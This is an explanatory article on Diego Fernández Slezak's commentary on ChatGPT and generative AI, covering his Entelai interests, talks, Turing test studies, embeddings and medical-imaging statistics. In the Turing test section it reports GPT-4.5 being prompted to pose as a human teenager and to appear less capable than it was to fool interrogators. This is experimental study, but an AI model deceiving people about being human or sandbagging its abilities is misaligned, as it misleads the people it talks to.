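# Diego Fernández Slezak's public commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI

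## Who Fernández Slezak is and where he has spoken about AI

Diego Fernández Slezak is an Argentine computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and its uses in neuroscience and medicine. He teaches at the University of Buenos Aires (UBA), holds a research post at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and co-founded Entelai, a company that sells medical AI. He also explains AI in Spanish to people outside his field, including general readers, chemists, neurologists and intellectual property lawyers. In recent years, much of this commentary has been about generative AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from large collections of examples and then produce new text, images or sound. The best-known is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022.

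### Research and posts

He took both his degrees at UBA. His CONICET profile, *Fernandez Slezak, Diego*, dates his first degree, in computer science, to 1998–2003 and his doctorate to 2004–2010. His doctoral research was on parameter estimation in complex biological models, which means finding the numerical values that make a mathematical model of a living system fit the measurements. The work earned him a YPF Foundation prize and an IBM doctoral fellowship, according to his speaker biography in *Simposio IA 2025* (2025), the programme of a conference at Fleni, a neurological institute in Buenos Aires. His later honours include a Microsoft Faculty Fellowship in 2014, a Google research award for Latin America, and a diploma of merit from Argentina's Konex Foundation in 2023.

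He created and directs the Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at UBA. His rank at CONICET is "independent researcher", the third of five grades on the council's career ladder, which doesn't mean that he works outside an institution. He works at the Institute of Computer Science Research, which the council and the university run together.

His speciality is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He uses it to characterise mental states, on the premise that the way people talk carries measurable traces of how they are thinking. He described how this work began in an interview for El Cronista's *Una app argentina promete detectar enfermedades mentales con un smartphone*, an undated article from about 2016. About eight years earlier, he and his colleagues had set out to test a theory of the Princeton psychologist Julian Jaynes, who held that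 human introspection developed over history and that ancient literature records the change. They built a program to measure introspection in those texts, and its results matched the theory. Fernández Slezak said openly that they had wanted this result, so the exercise was a check on the tool and a fairly weak test of the theory.

Psychiatrists who noticed the group's work offered it data that they had no means of analysing themselves. The researchers then measured changes in the speech of bipolar patients, people with schizophrenia and ecstasy users, looking in each case for what the psychiatrists had specified. The result Fernández Slezak called the most important came from 35 patients whom doctors had judged to be at risk of schizophrenia. The doctors followed them for about two and a half years, and six developed the illness. He told El Cronista that the program had identified from the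 first interviews, with 100 percent accuracy, who would develop it and who would not.

Six cases is a small sample. Even if the program had never seen these patients' outcomes during development, catching all six is statistically compatible (at the usual 95 percent level) with a true detection rate of only about 54 percent. The history is still relevant to his comments on generative AI, because Fernández Slezak had been getting computers to process language for well over a decade when ChatGPT appeared.

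### Entelai and his commercial interest

He founded Entelai in 2017 with Mauricio Farez, a neurologist and Fleni researcher who is now its chief executive. The project began in 2014, according to *Inteligencia artificial*, an undated La Nación profile of the two founders, probably from around 2019. Fernández Slezak told the newspaper that they decided to go ahead because they had reached an advanced stage of development and nobody else was doing the same thing. The two were also academic partners, and both signed *Artificial intelligence and Neurology: The lurking revolution*, a position paper by Fernández Slezak, Dorr and colleagues.

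Entelai sells medical image analysis software and a chatbot, Entelai Doc, that asks patients about their symptoms. Fernández Slezak is a founder of the company and its chief technology officer, so he stands to gain when hospitals and clinics adopt medical AI.

Entelai features in much of his public work. Argentina.gob.ar's *Inteligencia artificial y ciencia de datos* lists him as a speaker on machine learning as diagnostic support in radiology, at a government event on AI and health crises. It puts Entelai beside his name and does not mention the university. He also co-wrote *Estudio comparativo de herramientas de inteligencia artificial para el diagnóstico* (Alessandro, Nuñez and colleagues), which compares Entelai Doc with another symptom checker. All four authors give Entelai as their affiliation, so the company was in effect evaluating its own product.

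Fernández Slezak's commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, but not to reject them. People who build a medical system often know its weak points better than anyone else. His interest also matters much more for some statements than for others. If he tells patients that a medical chatbot needs something ChatGPT lacks, he is describing what his company sells, and readers should want evidence from outside the company. If he explains how a program learns from examples, or says that human-like AI is a long way off, it's hard to see how that would help his company sell anything.

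### ChatGPT and the call for people to explain it

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the model is given part of a real text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It writes a whole answer by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on human judgements of which answers were better, which is a large part of why it replies to a question instead of just continuing the text.

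Argentine researchers were already explaining the principle to the public before ChatGPT. In *¿Aprendizaje automágico?*, a book for general readers by Ferrante, Alonso Alemany and colleagues whose opening chapter is by Fernández Slezak, the speech researcher Luciana Ferrer describes how a phone keyboard learns to suggest the next word. She points out that nobody has to label the data by hand, because ordinary text already contains the right answers. This also made it possible to train on text at such a scale.

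After ChatGPT's release, newspapers needed experts to explain it, and public universities had people who could do so in Spanish. By April 2023, La Nación's *Inteligencia artificial* (2023) was reporting 100 million users and presenting a debate among experts from several fields about the technology's advantages and drawbacks. In El Litoral's *¿Cuáles son los límites de ChatGPT?*, Leandro Di Persia, of a joint institute of CONICET and the Universidad Nacional del Litoral, compared the system to a phone's text predictor, only "millions of times better". Three of Fernández Slezak's co-authors on the popular book come from the same institute. In Uruguay, La Mañana interviewed the professor Hugo Leonardo Rufiner and the philosopher Mariano Asla about ChatGPT and the dangers hidden in the words people use for AI.

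Fernández Slezak appears less in this press coverage than his background might suggest. There is no known long interview with him about generative AI in a national newspaper or on radio or television. An account of his commentary has to rely on a book chapter, talks, teaching documents and short quotations, which vary greatly in how well they can support claims about his views.

### The public record

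The chapter, "Una breve introducción a la inteligencia artificial" ("A brief introduction to artificial intelligence"), is the fullest source because he argues in it at length and in his own words. He wrote it for readers with no technical training, in a series where scientists describe their work in simple terms. He mentions neither ChatGPT nor generative AI in it. The publisher dates the book to 2022 without giving a month, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year. Parts of the text may well be several years older than the book, since his most recent figure for the speed of supercomputers is from 2016 and he places Alan Turing's question about whether machines can think, published in 1950, "fifty years ago".

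So the chapter almost certainly predates ChatGPT. He writes there that artificial general intelligence, by which he means a machine that people cannot tell from a human being, is still a long way off, but he is judging the AI of 2022 or earlier. Quoting that line as his verdict on later chatbots would be a mistake.

The record reaches the ChatGPT period with two talks from June 2024. One was for ASIPI, the Inter-American Association of Intellectual Property, whose members are mostly lawyers. Its only written record is the slide deck, Fernandez Slezak's *Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), which has headings but not the reasoning he gave aloud. On a slide of takeaways near the end, he wrote "No al oscurantismo tecnológico" (no to technological obscurantism), and under it he advised understanding the what and "not necessarily the how". He may have been warning the lawyers against fearing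 the technology, or against people who make it seem mysterious. The advice makes the second reading slightly more likely, but the slide doesn't settle it. He also advised them to look for the limitations of generative AI, but didn't name any on that slide.

The other talk was a seminar on 26 June 2024 in the organic chemistry department of UBA's Faculty of Exact and Natural Sciences. In the abstract, Fernández Slezak's *La Revolución de la Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2024), he promised to cover the main concepts and possible applications, and to introduce the debate over whether generative AI is making a better world or doing harm. The published description of his December 2017 TEDxRiodelaPlata talk, Fernández Slezak's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2017), subtitled "Friend or Enemy?", sets out a nearly identical debate. The question in 2017 was whether AI was going to produce a better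 world, and by 2024 it was how far generative AI is producing one. The video of the 2017 talk has drawn more than 200,000 views. Both texts show what he thought worth discussing, but neither gives his answer, so quoting "a better world" as his opinion would misuse the phrase.

The undated syllabus for Fernández Slezak's university course, *Seminario sobre inteligencia artificial generativa*, has five modules, only one of which has generative AI in its title. The course starts with definitions of AI, the Turing test (which a machine passes if people conversing with it cannot reliably tell it from a person) and two early programs: Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in the 1950s, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Machine learning, language processing and computer vision fill most of the rest. The newest item on the reading list is a 2022 edition of a standard textbook,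 and several others are about programs that play chess or draughts. This suggests that he wants students to see generative AI as a recent development in a long history. The first module also covers "ethical and futurist implications", but the syllabus doesn't show what he says about them.

Press quotations are his own statements, but journalists chose them and they tend to be short. The El Cronista and La Nación articles predate ChatGPT and concern psychiatry and medical imaging. El Heraldo's *Científicos de la UBA investigan cómo detectar el alzheimer con inteligencia artificial* dates from around or after his 2023 Konex prize and draws on a university press release about training a neural network to recognise early Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

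The one article in which Fernández Slezak discusses ChatGPT by name is the cover story of a hospital magazine. Fleni (2025) put the issue online early in the year, though its cover date is December 2024. He explains how ChatGPT differs from Entelai Doc, which Fleni was preparing to offer its patients, and predicts that AI will widen access to medical advice. The setting is promotional, and all three specialists quoted have had roles at Entelai. Farez has been its chief executive and Fernández Slezak its technology chief. The magazine introduces the third, the neurologist Lucas Alessandro, only by his Fleni post, but the symposium programme a few months later also names him as product owner of Entelai Doc. The quotations are good evidence of what Fernández Slezak thinks, but they don't reliably show that the product works as well as he and his colleagues believe.

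The latest item is that symposium, "Artificial Intelligence / Human Intelligence", which Fleni held on 25 April 2025. He spoke straight after the neuropsychologist Lucía Crivelli, whose subject was human intelligence. He was scheduled to speak for fifteen minutes, with half an hour for questions, covering AI from the perceptron, an artificial neuron of the 1950s, to agents based on language models, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The only account of what he said is Tech Health Science's *From Language to Diagnosis* (2025), a blog's translated repost of a news report, according to which he and Crivelli drew parallels between human and artificial intelligence. This translated paraphrase is weak evidence on its own, but it fits a remark that El Heraldo quotes directly. He told the newspaper that researchers who come to AI from neuroscience hope to learn about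 the structure of the human brain from the artificial network, "and the other way round".

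## What counts as intelligence, and how generative AI works

Fernández Slezak begins his chapter in the book by Ferrante and colleagues with a failed prediction from a 1956 summer seminar at Dartmouth College in the United States, where the term "artificial intelligence" originated. The founders of the field discussed how to turn the growing power of computers into intelligent systems. They expected to solve the problem within a decade, a conclusion he calls hastily optimistic.

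Fernández Slezak says the founders of AI had two aims. The first was to build machines that solve a wide range of problems, and he thinks the field has been extremely successful at this, since control towers, aircraft, and traffic and health systems already run on AI principles. The second was to build a machine that simulates human intelligence well enough to pass for a person, mistakes included, and he thinks that effort has been much less fruitful.

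Fernández Slezak uses Alan Turing's approach to judge whether a machine has managed the imitation. He expects that surveying many people on whether machines can think would only start an argument about what thinking is. Turing skipped the definition and looked at behaviour, a solution Fernández Slezak calls very astute. Under this approach, a machine that passes for a person counts as artificial intelligence.

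His other two definitions follow from this one. Weak AI imitates people within a small domain. Someone playing chess online may not notice that the opponent is a program, particularly since programs can play badly as well as brilliantly, but would notice as soon as the interaction moved beyond chess. (Many writers call this "narrow AI" and keep "weak AI" for the philosopher John Searle's contrast between simulating a mind and having one.) Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, imitates people convincingly in every domain.

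Fernández Slezak ties AGI to the imitation aim, which is unusual. Most definitions require the ability to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do, which sounds more like the founders' problem-solving aim. In 2022 the choice made little practical difference, because no machine came close to meeting either definition.

### Deep Blue, Watson and the long road

AI doesn't have to imitate people, and Fernández Slezak points out that it has often outperformed them by working differently. His main example is Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that played the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997. Deep Blue used brute force, evaluating an enormous number of possible moves in parallel and picking the best. Kasparov sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table", a line that Fernández Slezak quotes in the chapter and again in his 2024 slides. Kasparov was describing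 a game he lost in 1996. He went on to win that match, but Deep Blue won the rematch a year later. His reaction casts some doubt on Turing's criterion, because one of the best players in history saw something human in a machine that, as the chapter puts it, was only calculating moves very quickly.

IBM's next challenge was *Jeopardy!*, an American general knowledge quiz. Besides being fast, its system, Watson, had to decode the question, search for information, choose among the results and put together an answer. In 2011 it beat the show's champions by a wide margin. The chapter describes Watson transcribing spoken questions and consulting the internet, but in the contest it received the clues as text and worked offline, from documents IBM had already loaded. The task was therefore narrower than he describes, which if anything helps his argument, since Watson, like Deep Blue, could do only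 the task it was built for.

He credits this progress partly to faster hardware. The fastest supercomputer of 1996 performed 368.2 billion operations a second, and the fastest of 2016 performed more than 93 quadrillion. He describes this as a millionfold increase, though his figures work out at about 250,000-fold. But he considers machine learning the real revolution, especially deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Experts used to write the rules that a computer followed, whereas the newer programs infer the rules from large amounts of data.

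He then adds that practically all the systems that claim to use AI contain only one of its branches, typically machine learning. This mild criticism is the closest the chapter comes to a comment on hype. He objects to the label as an overstatement, but doesn't suggest that the products fail to work.

In the final paragraph, he writes that the road to AGI "aún es largo" (is still long). He gives no number of years. Strictly speaking, he claims only that much remains to be done, and that could still happen quickly.

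### Passing for human

The clearest test of his criterion so far is *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025). An interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with two "witnesses" at once, one a person and the other an AI system, and after at most five minutes had to pick the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

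Two of the language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The persona prompt also gave it a character: a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words. This is how often interrogators picked the machine as the human:

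| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA (1960s chatbot) | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators can't tell the difference, the machine should win about half the time. Jones and Bergen therefore count it as a pass when the win rate isn't significantly below 50 percent. Careless interrogators who guessed at random would produce the same result, which is why ELIZA took part. Its low score shows that people could identify a machine when there was a detectable difference. Both of the newer models passed in both groups with the persona prompt, but they clearly failed among the undergraduates with the basic prompt.

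GPT-4.5's 73 percent is strange, because a perfect imitation would be judged human half the time. Interrogators evidently noticed a difference between the two witnesses and took it as evidence that the machine was the human. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue that a machine should never outperform people on a Turing test, and that such a result points to a faulty experiment. They also object that the same people served as interrogators and witnesses, which may have confused them, that nobody earned a bonus for a correct answer, and that accuracy fell as the rounds went on, when practice should have raised it.

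They also ran two versions of their own experiment. In the simple version, people chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always an AI. In the stricter version, a tester had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side. The person was trying to help the tester, and both earned a bonus if the tester got it right. When the AI was prompted to act human, testers were correct in 18 of 41 simple tests (44 percent) and 22 of 31 strict ones (71 percent).

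So the set-up matters a lot, but the experiment by Rahimov and colleagues can't show that GPT-4.5 would have failed under the same conditions. They used a model with one billion parameters, against 405 billion for the larger LLaMa, and nine of the 31 testers in the strict version still took it for the human. They also cite a study by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97 percent of cases. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, so it's hard to know how much the extra time contributed to that result.

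The safest conclusion is that by early 2025 a language model playing a suitable character could pass for a person in a few minutes of chat with a non-expert. That meets Fernández Slezak's definition of AGI only if a short chat is enough. He set no time limit, but he said that weak AI is recognizable as a machine outside its domain, and few people get far enough outside that domain in five minutes of small talk to notice.

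The conversations also did little to test intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only about 12 percent. A witness's ignorance of something was one of the better reasons for deciding it was human. The persona prompt accordingly told the model that it lacked broad knowledge of the world and shouldn't pretend otherwise. GPT-4.5 did better when instructed to look less capable than it was. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence.

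Fernández Slezak partly anticipated this when he wrote that the imitation must include human mistakes. That makes his definition awkward, though, because a machine that did every job better than people and didn't try to hide it would fail his test for AGI, while a charming chatbot that couldn't do any job might pass.

### Doing the work

Fernández Slezak's own university course offers an alternative, with a syllabus that puts particular emphasis on designing rational agents. In the standard textbook on his reading list, a rational agent is a system that acts to get the best expected outcome. It doesn't matter whether the system resembles a person, and the natural way to assess it is to give it tasks.

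*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by evaluators. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at its high-effort setting, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

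Fernández Slezak was right that the AI of 2022 or earlier had a "long road" ahead. The 2.5 percent score would still have supported him in late 2025, seven months after GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, because an agent that fails 97 projects out of 100 is far from generally competent. It also shows that passing for human has little to do with being able to do the work. The 41.3 percent score is much harder to reconcile with his view. The best agent still fails most of the projects, and remote freelancing excludes all physical work, but the top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Someone who described current AI as "still a long way off" would need a better argument than the chapter provides.

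It's unknown whether he would repeat it himself. His 2024 slides don't discuss AGI. One heading refers to research on "IAG" in health. In Spanish those letters can stand for either general or generative artificial intelligence, but the second is much more likely in a talk about generative AI. His 2025 talk at Fleni covered agents, the kind of system that the Remote Labor Index tests, but there's no record of how capable he said they were.

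### Generative AI as a search through possible images

In 2024, Fernández Slezak explained generative AI to intellectual property lawyers by counting possible images. His slides start with all possible 512-by-512-pixel images in 24-bit colour. These include every digital photograph, painting or diagram in that format, even those nobody has made yet.

The count goes like this. Each pixel has 24 bits, so it can take any of 2^24 colours, or 16,777,216. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pixels, and the colour of one places no restriction on the colour of the next, so the possibilities multiply:

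(2^24)^(512 × 512) = 2^6,291,456

This number has about 1.9 million digits, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has around 80.

One slide has the correct formula, but the next gives the total as "4.34 billones", which is 4.34 trillion in English, because a Spanish *billón* is a million million. He doesn't show how he got this figure, but it is close to the roughly 4.4 trillion you get by multiplying 2^24 by 512 × 512 instead of raising it to that power. That product is the number of ways to choose one pixel and give it a colour. Even a two-pixel image has 281 trillion versions. The slip doesn't damage his explanation, which works better with the correct number.

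Almost all of these images are worthless. If you set every pixel at random you get coloured static, and you could repeat this for the lifetime of the universe without seeing a face. A program can't search the space image by image, and even billions of training pictures cover practically none of it. But a model can learn from them which regions hold plausible images. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, shadows are consistent with the position of the light, and eyes come in pairs. A model that has learned enough of these regularities can produce an image that looks right but appears nowhere in its training data.

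His example is thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that displays realistic photographs of people who don't exist. Its program was made by training two neural networks against each other. One generated faces, the other learned to distinguish them from real photographs, and both improved as training went on. Once trained, the first network turns a list of random numbers into a face. Small changes to the numbers change the face slightly, so you can move gradually from one plausible face to another. The only text on the slides that follow is the heading "Explorando universos" (exploring universes), which probably refers to this process.

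A user usually wants a particular picture and describes it in a prompt. Generators of images, text and voice all need this human input, as he notes on a later slide. The prompt narrows the search from images that are plausible in general to those that are plausible given the description. Many current generators start from random noise and remove it in small steps, with the prompt influencing each step. A vast number of images would still suit a request for a cat on a red sofa, and a different random start leads to a different one.

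The same reasoning applies to text, although he does the arithmetic only for images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token passages has 470 digits, and nearly all of those passages are gibberish. A language model produces readable passages by repeatedly predicting a likely next token. Similarly, the persona prompt in the Turing test steered GPT-4.5 towards text a laconic teenager would type, and its win rate rose from 36 to 73 percent without any change to the model.

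The picture also helps explain why a model can produce something plausible but false. The faces on that website look entirely real but belong to nobody. A language model can similarly produce a court ruling, with a convincing title and date, that no court ever issued. The slides don't include this point, though it may be the consequence that matters most to an audience of lawyers.

### Whether computers think or create

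In the abstract for his 2024 seminar for chemists, Fernández Slezak asks whether computers can think and whether they can be creative, but he answers neither question. The abstract opens with its only plain assertion, that AI is transforming our lives very deeply and at dizzying speed. So he clearly thought the technology was important, which is compatible with believing that human-like AI was far away.

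Straight after the questions, Fernández Slezak credits Yuval Harari with the idea that with giant language models we have "hacked" the human operating system. Harari had argued in 2023 that AI had hacked language, which he called the operating system of human civilisation. The remark is about machines' power to influence people through language. They could have that power without thinking, so quoting the remark doesn't amount to answering yes.

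The chapter at least shows how he would approach the question of whether machines can think, since he praises Turing for replacing it with one about behaviour. If he followed that approach strictly, he would lean towards saying that any machine that passes a demanding enough test can think. But he wrote the chapter before any machine had passed such a test, and people sometimes reconsider a criterion once something meets it.

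His counting exercise doesn't settle whether a generator can be creative. The space of possible images includes a digital copy of anything a human artist paints, yet nobody concludes that painters merely find pictures. The same fact therefore can't show that a generator only finds pictures and never creates them. A better test would look at how the picture came about, such as whether the system can tell a good result from a merely plausible one or aim for something unlike its training examples. Nothing in the abstract or the slides indicates where he stands on that.

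He is more concrete about what language models can do in an office. He presented a legal search tool to the lawyers, and its next steps include using language models to pick out names and other entities in documents, and to draft and fill in templates. People can use a model for these jobs, which require fluent handling of text and produce results that someone can check, without settling whether it thinks.

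## Practical uses, present harms and existential risk

In 2024, Fernández Slezak advised the intellectual property lawyers to understand what generative AI does, and not necessarily how it works. He also said that once it is everywhere, people will need the skills to keep a critical perspective, look for limitations and explore the tools systematically. His advice is reasonably consistent, because someone who knows what a tool should do can test whether it does it without knowing how it works.

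People treat a lot of technology this way. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. That worked for pain, since patients could tell whether it had gone. But it took decades to establish that aspirin can damage the stomach, because a patient who bleeds weeks later has no obvious reason to suspect the aspirin.

Knowing what an AI tool does is enough when users would notice it failing. Otherwise, they also need to know something about how it works, or have figures from someone who has tested it for failures. Fernández Slezak's own examples include both kinds of case.

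### Searching a million legal opinions

The search tool he showed the lawyers, Proyecto Cero, covers a million *dictámenes* (formal legal opinions) in Buenos Aires Province. The 20 lawyers and 200 assistant lawyers who use it helped to develop it. Many of the features are modest. The new screen looks like the old one, the existing filters remain, and the program runs on the province's own servers. Users can search for an exact phrase or a particular law and exclude terms. He also lists a shorter search time of about four seconds.

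The technology behind it is embeddings. A model trained on text converts each opinion into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. The program converts the lawyer's query in the same way and returns the opinions whose numbers are closest. One common measure of closeness, for two lists a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

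The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. A search for "dismissal" can therefore find an opinion that mentions only "termination of employment".

A lawyer who opens an opinion and reads it doesn't need to know how the search works, because she can see for herself whether the opinion is relevant. But if she wants to say that no earlier opinion deals with her question, she needs to know which kind of search she ran, which takes only a minute to explain. If an exact-phrase search returns nothing, the phrase isn't in the collection, barring scanning errors. A similarity search always has a closest match, so it can return a page of results when nothing relevant exists. It can also rank the one relevant opinion too low for anyone to see. Opinions that reach opposite conclusions may get very similar scores, since they share most of their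 vocabulary.

She could also follow his advice about systematic exploration. Suppose she picks 30 opinions she knows well, searches for each in her own words, and finds all 30 near the top of the results. If the tool fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n searches is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, so even after 30 successful searches, the failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 searches without a failure.

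For a legal search tool, 30 test searches may well be enough, particularly if the old system was worse. Medicine often needs much lower error rates, and no individual doctor can do enough testing to confirm them.

### Three jobs for AI in medical imaging

Fernández Slezak told the lawyers that AI can help doctors with images in three ways. It can act as a second reader to improve detection of certain diseases. It can measure things that doctors previously couldn't, such as atrophy (the loss of tissue). It can also triage scans by deciding which need analysis, and he links this to smoother processes and lower costs. The specialities he names are chest X-rays, mammography and brain measurements in multiple sclerosis.

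This is consistent with the end of his chapter in the book by Ferrante and colleagues, where he writes that current AI lets people explore new frontiers by combining human and artificial intelligence, which he says many people like to call augmented intelligence. The idea is attractive, but how far a person can correct the machine depends heavily on the job.

When a program used as a second reader raises a false alarm, the doctor looks again, and at worst the patient has an unnecessary biopsy. If it misses something, the doctor is no worse off than without it, unless she has started to rely on it. A program's measurements are harder to check. People with multiple sclerosis often lose 1 percent of their brain volume a year or less, which nobody can reliably see by eye, so a doctor who doesn't know the program's margin of error can't tell disease from noise. In triage, there may be no doctor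 to notice a mistake, because the savings come from spending less time on scans the program marks as safe.

His slide on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is a good place to apply his advice to look for limitations. It describes images from the ISIC competitions in classifying skin lesions. Between 2017 and 2020, these offered about 58,000 different images, of which about 53,000 were benign and "sólo" (only) 5,000 malignant.

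The following example is not Fernández Slezak's. A program that labeled every image benign, without analyzing it, would get 53,000 out of 58,000 right, an accuracy of 91 percent, but would detect no melanomas. A program that correctly identified 90 percent of the melanomas and 90 percent of the benign lesions would have an accuracy of 90 percent. Anyone who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the first program, even though it is useless for detecting melanoma.

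The share of the second program's alarms that are real also depends on how common melanoma is among the images a clinic gives it. On the competition images, it would raise 9,800 alarms, of which 4,500 (46 percent) would be real melanomas. If only 1 percent of 58,000 images were malignant, it would raise 6,264 alarms, of which 522 (8 percent) would be real. The program is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second a doctor should expect about 92 percent of alarms to be false.

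Luciana Ferrer writes in her chapter of the same book that developers must evaluate a system on examples they haven't used to build it, ideally ones that represent its eventual use. A program meant to detect anger in customers phoning to complain should be tested on recordings of such calls, because it may behave quite differently on family conversations. Doctors can apply this rule without understanding neural networks, by asking which patients the developers tested the program on, how many cases it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

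### A trial with 106,000 women

For mammography, a much better answer to those questions came in January 2026, when Gommers and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* in The Lancet. They reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. This combines triage with something close to a second reading, two of the jobs on Fernández Slezak's list.

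Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44 percent reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. This figure matters because these cancers are often more aggressive, whereas screening can find slow-growing cancers that might never have harmed anyone. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

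The trial strongly supports Fernández Slezak's view that AI can help doctors read images. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can replace them, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It also doesn't show that Entelai's mammography product works equally well, since it tested another company's program on Swedish women. By Ferrer's rule, a Latin American hospital would want results from patients and equipment like its own.

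### Getting a medical program approved and used

Users can't run such trials themselves, so someone else has to do the checking. Farez, Entelai's chief executive, who founded the company with Fernández Slezak, says in *Mi viaje de la academia a la implementación* that there were no rules for such products in 2018. The founders therefore approached ANMAT, Argentina's regulator of medicines and medical devices. Officials asked whether the product was a drug or a machine that emitted signals, and whether the office had a storeroom for drugs. The company had to set one up to comply. Approval took more than a year. Farez says Entelai was the first company to get it in Argentina, and that approval in Brazil followed.

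The storeroom requirement is absurd for a program that analyses images, but Farez says regulation improved the company. It was a pain, he says, but outside auditors forced the company to meet quality standards that academic researchers don't usually think about.

Doctors were the next obstacle. Farez, a neurologist, calls his profession fairly conservative and says doctors change how they work when they see evidence and see colleagues changing. The early feedback was harsh. Entelai then tried to win over hospitals that already used a similar American system, offering local support and a program trained in Latin America. The Albert Einstein hospital in Brazil switched, which Farez says was partly because Entelai had adapted the program to doctors' existing habits. He says more than 60 large Latin American hospitals now use it. Proyecto Cero's familiar-looking screen suggests that its developers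 had also learned to design around those habits.

Farez also cites a study that Entelai ran with multiple sclerosis specialists from the Argentine Neurological Society. When the doctors had the AI's information about a patient, they changed the medication and the prognosis. He concludes that they were treating their patients better, but the evidence he gives does not show this, because a changed prescription can be a worse one. Showing an improvement would require following the patients and comparing their outcomes, as Gommers and colleagues did when they counted the cancers that appeared after screening.

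Around 2019 the company began work on virtual assistants that talk directly to patients. Farez says the reasoning was that it made no sense to wait for a human doctor when an AI assistant could resolve many problems. Hospital and insurance lawyers delayed the assistants. Farez calls these lawyers a frequent barrier to innovation but says their work is necessary and improves the product.

This account comes only from Farez, who sells the product, though some of it, such as his praise for regulation, isn't what you'd expect from a sales pitch. Fernández Slezak went through the same approval process but may have a different opinion of it.

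### What Fernández Slezak has said about harm

Fernández Slezak has said much less about AI's harms than about its uses. In the abstract for his 2024 seminar for chemists, he wrote that experts were debating generative AI's effects, but he named no particular harm. The only examples he promised were of AI already used in medicine and of new fields of study that generative AI opens up.

Fernández Slezak comes closest to a warning when he borrows Yuval Harari's line about hacking the human operating system. Harari argued in The Economist in April 2023 that laws, money and religions all depend on stories people tell each other, so a machine that has mastered language can influence every institution. He worried about mass-produced political propaganda and about chatbots that win people's trust through fake intimacy. He wanted governments to halt the irresponsible release of AI tools to the public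 and to require AI systems to disclose that they are AI.

None of this is in the abstract. Fernández Slezak also writes that "we" did the hacking, whereas Harari blamed AI. He may be deliberately putting responsibility on people, or he may have been quoting from memory. Either way, he uses the line to convey how much language models have changed, which is weak evidence that he shares Harari's fears or supports his proposals.

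Harari's argument can also be challenged, because producing persuasive text was never the main difficulty for propagandists. They have usually had more trouble getting people to pay attention and believe them. On the other hand, a chatbot, unlike a pamphlet, can hold a separate conversation with each person, and the Turing test results suggest many people wouldn't realise they were talking to a machine.

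Fernández Slezak has made no known public statement on job losses, disinformation, how governments should regulate AI, or the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. His closest known comment on bias is his melanoma slide, which concerns a shortage of one type of image rather than the unfair treatment of people.

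He has also made no known statement about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. This silence doesn't show what he thinks about it, because nearly all his recorded talks were to professionals who wanted to know what AI could do in their field, and a speaker might leave extinction out of such a talk whether he worried about it or dismissed it. His belief that human-like AI was still a long way off doesn't show his view either, because a system could be dangerous without passing for a person, and someone who thinks a danger is distant can still want to prepare for it.

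### Bias, ownership and danger to humanity

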